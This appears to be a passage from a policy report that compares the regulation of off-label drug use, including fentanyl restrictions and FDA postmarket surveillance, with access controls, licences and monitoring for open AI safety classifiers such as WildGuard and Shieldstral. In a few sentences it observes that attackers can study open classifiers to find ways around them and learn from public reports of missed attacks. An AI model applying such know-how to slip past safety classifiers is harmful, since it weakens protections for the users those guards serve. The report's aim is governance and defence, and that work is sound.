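Kotake and colleagues' estimate for people under 20 looks unreliable. They report an immediate drop of 47% for the whole group, but their separate estimates are 3% for males and 11% for females, and a combined figure should lie between those two. The data also can't show whether the rules prevented misuse or kept the drug from patients who needed it.

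### Fast-acting fentanyl

The FDA concluded that one of its stricter programmes had failed. The programme covered fast-acting forms of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, that patients absorb through the mouth or nose. These products are approved only for sudden bouts of cancer pain in patients whose bodies are already used to opioids. In anyone else, a dose can stop breathing. Prescribing them to patients without cancer is therefore off-label, and they are contraindicated for anyone who lacks opioid tolerance.

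From March 2012, doctors and pharmacists had to complete a course, patients had to enrol and sign an agreement, and distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) covers about 100,000 Medicare prescriptions from 2010 to 2014. Prescribing fell by 26.7% when the programme began, but started to rise about a year later and returned to near its earlier level. Over the whole period, 72% of prescriptions went to patients without cancer, and the programme made no clear difference to that share.

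The drop was about as large for patients with cancer (26.9%) as for those without (27.0%), so the programme seems to have discouraged prescribing in general, including to the patients the drug was meant for. The number of prescribers stayed lower even after prescribing recovered, which means that fewer doctors were each writing more prescriptions. The recovery coincided with rising sales of a spray called Subsys, whose manufacturer stood to gain from more prescriptions and reportedly helped doctors and patients complete the programme's paperwork.

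The best result was a fall in the share of first prescriptions that went to patients with no known opioid tolerance. That share was about 30% before the programme, dropped by about 6 percentage points when it started, and continued to decline.

The manufacturers' own data were less encouraging. For *Assessment of the FDA risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents through a freedom of information request. These included an analysis of insurance claims after four years, which found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) were not opioid-tolerant. A year later, the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product.

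These figures are higher than Fleischman's partly because the definitions differ. The manufacturers counted patients as tolerant only if they had taken opioids for at least seven continuous days immediately before the fentanyl prescription, while Fleischman and colleagues also accepted a high enough average dose over longer periods of up to 90 days. Insurance records can also miss drugs that a patient received in hospital or paid for in cash. The programme may have reduced contraindicated use and still left far too much of it. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* found that more than half of the patients using other opioids labelled only for tolerant patients also had no recorded tolerance.

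Ignorance doesn't explain much of this. In the survey after five years, 92% of the doctors who replied knew that the drugs were contraindicated for patients without opioid tolerance. But only about 10% of those invited took part before the survey closed, and they may have been better informed than the rest.

The programme had two other weaknesses that matter for models. First, the original form included the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After complaints that this requirement restricted doctors' judgement, the FDA replaced it with a statement that began "I understand" and defined tolerance. Second, according to Rollman and colleagues, the manufacturers were responsible for finding and removing doctors who broke the rules. The manufacturers reported no such cases and removed nobody, even though their own claims analysis suggested that thousands of patients were unsuitable.

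In December 2020, the FDA approved stricter rules that require doctors to document opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription and pharmacies to check for changes each time they dispense the drug (FDA, *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*, 2024). In August 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking these products, manufacturers announced that they would stop production. The stricter rules may have contributed to the decline in use, but so may other events, such as the prosecution of the founder of Subsys's manufacturer.

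### Use restrictions in model licences

The table lists four ways to restrict access to a model, from weakest to strongest.

| Control | What the maker can check | Effect on copies that users pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use clause | Nothing, unless a breach becomes public | Applies on paper |
| Automatic gate | That the user completed a form | None, unless the licence limits sharing |
| Human vetting | The applicant's identity and stated purpose, once | None, unless the licence limits sharing |
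| Hosted access without weights | Every request | Users have no copy to pass on |

An acceptable-use clause lists the purposes that a licence forbids. Several machine-learning licences, such as OpenRAIL, have one, and typical entries include surveillance and medical decision-making. The clause can work only if people who build on the model know about it, and two large studies suggest that they often don't.

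Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of popular Hugging Face models. They confirmed from the code that each program ran the model, then scanned the project for licences. Among projects that used a model with a machine-learning licence, only 0.4% kept that type of licence. Overall, they counted 35.5% of the links between models and projects as violations, mostly because a project with a permissive licence such as MIT used a model with restrictions.

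*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It found that applications kept the model's machine-learning licence 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that were built on StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 had dropped its machine-learning licence. Both studies found that the restrictions rarely reach the application's licence, but the 2026 figure is ten times the 2025 one, possibly because the later study included only models whose makers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

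These studies measure labels, and a missing label doesn't always mean a breach. Many programs contain only the model's name and fetch the weights from Hugging Face when they run, so the programmer could reasonably put an MIT licence on the code without claiming to relicense the model. The violation rate also depends on the rules researchers apply. The researchers' own rules flag 35.5% of the links examined in the 2025 study, while a European Commission compatibility table, which lacks rules for machine-learning licences, flags only 3.2%. An application without the StarCoder terms may also never do anything those terms forbid. Still, the studies establish that someone who reads only the application's licence will usually not learn of the restrictions.

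Courts can enforce software licences. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Milan ruling that a company lost its rights under an open-source licence by breaking the terms, so its commercial distribution became copyright infringement. But a licensor has to discover a breach before suing, and a company that uses a guard as a training reward needn't release anything that reveals it. The legal position is also in dispute. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley's paper *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Jewitt and colleagues advise anyone who needs compliance to add a contract or gated access, because "a restrictive license is not enforcement".

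Even an enforceable licence clause would be better suited to preventing malicious misuse than off-label use, which can be useful. If Meta's licence had allowed Llama Guard only for moderating conversations, it would have prohibited NVIDIA's detector for poisoned training data as well as the careless uses.

### WildGuard's download form

To download WildGuard, users give AI2 their name, organisation, state or country, email address and intended use. They then tick four boxes to acknowledge that the model may produce harmful material, promise to use it for research under AI2's guidelines, accept the privacy policy and certify that their answers are true. AI2 then grants access automatically.

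Suppose the owner of a Spanish forum enters "moderating comments in Spanish" as the intended use. Her answer shows that the language is off-label, but she gets the model anyway. She also has to tick the research box, although it doesn't describe her plans, which is poor practice for a form that relies solely on applicants' honesty.

Like the weakened fentanyl agreement, the form records that the user has accepted a rule but doesn't check that the use complies with it. WildGuard's Apache 2.0 licence weakens the form further, because it doesn't restrict purpose and lets users share the model with people who have never seen the form. It isn't clear how AI2 could enforce the rule against those people.

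One advantage of the form over an ordinary download is that it gives AI2 an email address and a stated purpose for everyone who completes it. If a test showed that WildGuard fails on Chinese answers, AI2 could write to the users who had mentioned Chinese. As in the Scottish dementia study, a direct letter can reach people who are already using the product. Even a partial list would be useful, since some addresses will be false and some purposes vague.

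The download form could let users choose a purpose and a language from a menu, then immediately show the relevant test results or state that none exist. The forum owner would then learn about the language limit before installing the model. Nobody has tested such a form on classifiers, but it would cost little and delay users by no more than a minute.

### Human vetting and hosted access

A maker could instead have staff read each application and refuse those that look unsuitable. A reviewer would notice the Spanish forum and could suggest a multilingual guard. But at ten minutes each, 1,000 applications a month would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Reviewers would also need to decide which risks are acceptable, and a small research group might struggle to explain an unusual use that turns out to be valuable.

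Like the automatic form, human vetting doesn't control what applicants do with the model once they have a copy. An approved user can later use it for a different purpose or, if the licence permits sharing, upload it elsewhere. The fentanyl programme required certified pharmacies and a new prescription for every supply, yet many unsuitable patients still received the drug. A single review before download gives the maker less control, so human vetting is probably better for advising applicants than for preventing misuse.

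Hosted access avoids this gap because the user never receives the weights. OpenAI already offers some of its classifiers this way through its Moderation API, which returns labels for text that developers send. A host can see the language and volume of requests, limit an account, and withdraw a faulty version for everyone at once. A million similar answers sent from one account in a day might suggest that the customer is using the classifier to train a model.

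Hosting is the only one of the four controls that lets the supplier refuse further supply, as a pharmacy can. It also burdens users the most. They have to send their text to the host, which a hospital or a bank may be unable to do. They can't retrain the classifier on their own examples, and if the host updates it, a researcher may be unable to repeat last year's evaluation. Hosting also can't control copies of a classifier that is already public.

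### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that restrictions would keep safety tools from the people who most need them. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, Vinay Rao of ROOST, which promotes open safety tools and was a partner in the release, said that organisations "deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies". In a Fortune report, *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute adds that small companies may be unable to train such a model themselves. He expects that sharing how defences work will cause some trouble in the short term but make them stronger in the long run.

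David Krueger of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, replies that open classifiers also help attackers, who can study them to find ways around them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts this drawback, but thinks determined attackers will succeed anyway and that an open classifier is still useful against less determined ones. His argument is strongest for companies that would otherwise have no classifier, because a company that can afford a private one has more to lose by publishing it.

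John Thickstun of Cornell University worries that the whole industry could adopt one company's idea of safety. Publishing weights may spread that company's standards, but hosted access would give the company more influence, because customers couldn't retrain the model. Policy-conditioned classifiers reduce the problem by letting users write their own rules, though the maker's training still affects how the model interprets them.

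Restrictions could delay or prevent research on off-label use. LatchBio tested Shieldstral within days of its release without needing Mistral's approval. It could have sent the same 73 tasks to a hosted version, provided the terms allowed it to publish the results. Jiao and Anderson couldn't have done their study with a hosted version, because they needed the weights to read the guards' internal activity.

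## Surveillance after release: adverse-event reporting and its counterpart for models

Drug trials leave out many of the people who later take the drug. Most patients treated for depression in ordinary outpatient practice would not have qualified for a typical antidepressant trial, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*. Approval trials also don't cover most off-label uses. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence of harm while a drug is on sale, a practice they call postmarket surveillance.

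Regulators find many drug safety problems after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. For 71 of them (32%), the FDA later added a boxed warning or issued a safety communication, or the drug left the market over safety concerns. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

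*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found a safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. This rate is much higher than the one Downing and colleagues found, but it includes ordinary new label warnings, which they did not count. Under their definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would qualify, though some had only about four years of follow-up. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* counts only boxed warnings and finds that 14 of 37 targeted cancer drugs gained at least one after approval.

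### Reports without a denominator

In the United States, doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect to the FDA, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The agency used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, for products ranging from vaccines to animal food. In March 2026 the FDA began merging the databases into the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

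The FDA warns that some reports are duplicates, that nobody has verified their contents and that a report doesn't prove the drug caused the event. They also can't give the rate of a side effect. The expected number of reports is

reports = n·q·s,

where n is the number of people taking the drug, q is the share who have the reaction, and s is the share of reactions that somebody reports. Suppose that people report 6% of reactions. A drug with 100,000 users and a 1% reaction rate would produce 60 reports, and so would a drug with 10,000 users and a 10% rate. The reports alone can't tell a regulator which drug is riskier.

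The figure of 6% is realistic. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share of unreported reactions was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Within that range, 100 reports could represent between about 560 and 5,000 reactions. Even among more serious reactions, 95% went unreported in five hospital studies.

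*Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, from June 2026, still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and relies on an estimate from 2006. The number of reports in the European database has grown since then, apparently because members of the public now report more non-serious reactions. That growth doesn't mean doctors report a larger share of serious reactions.

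A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee reports either. In March 2026 the FDA accused Novo Nordisk of "serious violations" in its reporting of possible side effects of semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, and cited three unreported deaths (PharmTech (2026)).

### Searching insurance records

The FDA's other main system, Sentinel, uses insurers' records instead of voluntary reports. *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) describes how insurers convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. The operations centre sends each insurer the same analysis program, and the insurers run it and return summary results, which the centre combines for the FDA. In April 2024 the network was receiving new data on 128.7 million people. Because the records show who took a drug as well as who fell ill, they provide the denominator that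 voluntary reports lack.

The two kinds of evidence work best together. For example, doctors give beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, to children for some approved uses and various unapproved ones. FDA staff found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low while being treated with the beta-blocker nadolol for a growth of blood vessels. A single report can't give a rate, so the FDA used Sentinel to study how many children took beta-blockers, what for, and how often they developed low blood sugar. It combined the results with voluntary reports, other published cases and poison centre data, then approved new warnings for the whole class.

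Sentinel can also follow a known off-label use for years. Some people with type 1 diabetes take SGLT2 inhibitors, which doctors commonly prescribe for type 2. Among type 1 patients who started these drugs off-label, the rate of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, did not decline between 2013 and 2024. An FDA committee saw this evidence when considering one of these drugs for type 1 patients with kidney disease. It voted 11 to 3 that the benefits had not been shown to outweigh the risks.

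The same data can support removing a restriction. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, had a REMS that required doctors to document regular blood tests. Sentinel analysts measured how well doctors followed the testing requirements and how often patients developed the blood disorder the tests detect. After reviewing this and other evidence, advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary, and the programme ended in June 2025.

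Most Sentinel studies have less dramatic results. Of 86 studies from 2022 to 2024, 17 led the FDA to conclude that no action was needed, while the system contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal. The FDA also searches the records for unsuspected side effects. So far, only two of these searches have produced alerts that it investigated further, and it closed both.

Insurance records often lack the necessary clinical detail. According to a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024), the FDA judged its main analysis system insufficient for 197 (about 60%) of the 330 safety concerns it raised between 2016 and 2021.

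### What open classifiers lack

Makers of open classifiers have little of what the beta-blocker study needed: a record of who took the drugs, some record of why, a harm that doctors could recognise, and an agency with the power to change the labels.

Makers of open classifiers have download counts, which measure file requests rather than use. If Mistral received 50 complaints that Shieldstral blocks harmless Thai posts, it couldn't tell whether 60 Thai forums were using it or 6,000. A drug regulator can look up at least a rough value for n in the equation above, but a classifier's maker knows neither n nor s. A rise in complaints could therefore mean more users, more errors or just a forum that complains more readily.

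The purpose for which someone uses a guard is harder to recover. The Quebec cohort included reasons for use because doctors entered one with each prescription, and insurers at least hold diagnoses, but a guard's maker has neither kind of record. Even the intended purpose can be unclear. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that regulators may struggle to confirm the bounds of a medical device's intended use when the device can take on diverse new tasks.

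Many classifier errors also go unnoticed. A patient who starts hallucinating will usually tell someone, but nothing appears on the screen when a classifier misses a threat, and no user sees it misjudge an answer in training. If hospital doctors leave most serious drug reactions unreported, classifier users are unlikely to report errors more reliably.

One good report about a classifier can be far more useful than one report about a drug, because anyone with the weights can check it. The FDA can't do that with most reports about drugs. A user who supplies the input, the model version, the prompt format and the threshold has given the maker nearly everything it needs to reproduce the error. Guards that reason before answering can vary between runs, so the maker needs to run them several times. The maker can then test a hundred similar inputs the same afternoon.

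The maker can't recall weights, but drug surveillance also mostly produces information, not withdrawals. Of the 123 safety events that Downing and colleagues counted, only 3 were withdrawals, and the other 120 were boxed warnings and safety communications. A model's maker can publish information just as freely, but it has no prescribers, pharmacies or customer list to help it reach people who already have a copy.

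### Monitoring that is still possible

Public issue trackers are the nearest thing to adverse-event reports. Hugging Face gives each model a discussion page, where a maker could pin a short form with fields for the purpose, the language, the model version, the input and the expected label. Reports of false alarms can safely be public. But attackers can learn what works from a report that a guard misses a certain kind of attack, so makers need a private address for such reports, as software companies have for security flaws.

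Outside audits don't depend on users noticing problems. LatchBio's biology test, for example, appeared within days of Shieldstral's release, while the first safety event for a new drug typically took years. Speed matters because a model may be replaced within months, as NVIDIA's March moderator was in June. The cancer drugs offer some support for planning such tests in advance. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for those analyses because it was already worried about the drugs, so the extra scrutiny may not explain the whole gap. A maker could still commit on the model card to testing one common off-label use every few months.

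When a test finds a problem, the maker should correct the model card and keep the old version visible. A useful correction would give the date, the affected versions, the use, the measured error rates and a better alternative. A researcher who had used WildGuard to judge Chinese answers in an earlier paper could then see whether the result needs checking. Corrections won't automatically reach altered copies, because the people who publish them, such as Metabaron6, write their own cards. Hugging Face could help by showing the original maker's notice on the page of every model whose uploader lists it as a derivative.

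Most programs that load a model never display its page, so developers can miss notices posted there. Guardrail libraries, the software packages that run guards for developers, could check a public list of notices when they load a model and print any that apply to its version. Developers already receive warnings about insecure packages in much the same way. A hospital that runs its copy offline wouldn't see the notice, nor would anyone who had written their own loading code.

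None of these measures gives an error rate in real use. To get one, organisations running a guard have to check some of its decisions and share the results, which many can't do if it means sending out their users' messages. A maker could avoid this problem by following Sentinel's design and publishing a small program that each participating organisation runs on its own labelled sample. The organisation would send back only four totals (harmful items flagged and passed, harmless items flagged and passed), along with what it uses the guard for, the language and the sampling method.

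Suppose a forum's guard flags 500 posts in a week and passes 10,000. Moderators read all the flagged posts and find 200 harmful. They also read a random 300 of the passed posts and find 3 harmful, which suggests that the guard missed about 100 in total. Its estimated recall is

200 / (200 + 100) = 67%.

This is based on only three posts, and the 95% interval for recall runs from about 41% to 85%. If ten similar forums found the same proportions and pooled their totals, the interval would narrow to roughly 58% to 74%. That would be enough evidence to advise a new forum not to rely on the guard alone.

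The main burden is the moderators' time, since reading 300 posts takes an afternoon or so. Volunteers would also be a biased sample. Teams that check their guards probably choose and configure them more carefully than average, so the pooled error rates would be a little too low. Companies also have a reason not to admit that their filter fails, even in a confidential report.

### What European law requires

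The European Union's AI Act is the main law that attaches duties to the purpose of an AI system. It defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so Mistral's "And more…" could count as part of Shieldstral's purpose. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Much off-label use would fit this definition, including harmless or useful cases for which "misuse" is a poor description.

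Providers have to consider foreseeable misuse only if their system is high-risk, a category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices. They must assess the risks of such misuse and mention it in the instructions. They must also run postmarket monitoring that actively collects performance data throughout the system's life, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it and tell the provider about risks they find.

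Ordinary chat moderation isn't on the high-risk list, but a classifier can become high-risk if its purpose changes. For example, an employer might download a guard and use it to filter out job applications that sound aggressive. Filtering job applications is a listed high-risk use, so the employer legally becomes the provider and takes on the monitoring duties. The original provider generally has to cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence on the model card can serve as that statement, even if no user reads it.

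For open classifiers, these duties fall almost entirely on users. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless somebody places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under its rules on prohibited practices or transparency. A maker that publishes a chat-moderation guard under Apache 2.0 would normally have no duty to monitor it. Makers of the largest general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents even if the weights are open. But the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group only if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and a small guard like Shieldstral is far below that threshold.

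The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that have separate safety rules, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. On that timetable, the employer has another year before these rules require it to monitor anything.

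This division of responsibility makes sense because the employer knows the purpose and can see the errors. But the employer has no general duty to tell the maker of an exempt guard what it finds, so several employers could each discover the same fault without anyone warning other users.

### Weaker tests in exchange for monitoring

The FDA is considering whether good monitoring could justify less evidence before a product goes on sale. It asked for comments on this and other ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper dated 18 August 2026, and the comment period closed on 19 October. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy.

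Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the central passage, in which the FDA's device centre considers whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring once the device is on the market. This monitoring could include repeating the original benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift, a gradual change in performance. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of this work.

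The case for the trade starts from the limits of testing. Law (2025) reports in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* that companies mostly test AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which the FDA says are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. Innolitics adds that a study before launch covers one version of a model and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. It thinks the trade would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence. Innolitics is hardly neutral, since it is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, and its representative proposed this same trade to an FDA committee in 2024.

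Monitoring, however, detects a failure only after it has affected patients. The FDA has made a similar trade-off before with accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness on early evidence while it completes further studies. In Downing and colleagues' data, drugs approved this way had about twice the rate of later safety events. Of the 52 cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied, 11 later lost their initial approval. Patients with no other treatment may reasonably accept that risk, but it is harder to justify when a well-tested alternative exists.

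A company that hosts its classifier could reasonably release it with some questions open and watch the traffic for answers. A company that publishes the weights can't do this. It can rerun its benchmarks, but the weights don't change by themselves, so it would mostly get the same results. The text that users feed in and the job they give the model do change, but the company sees neither. It therefore has to answer more of those questions before release, including for the off-label uses it can foresee.
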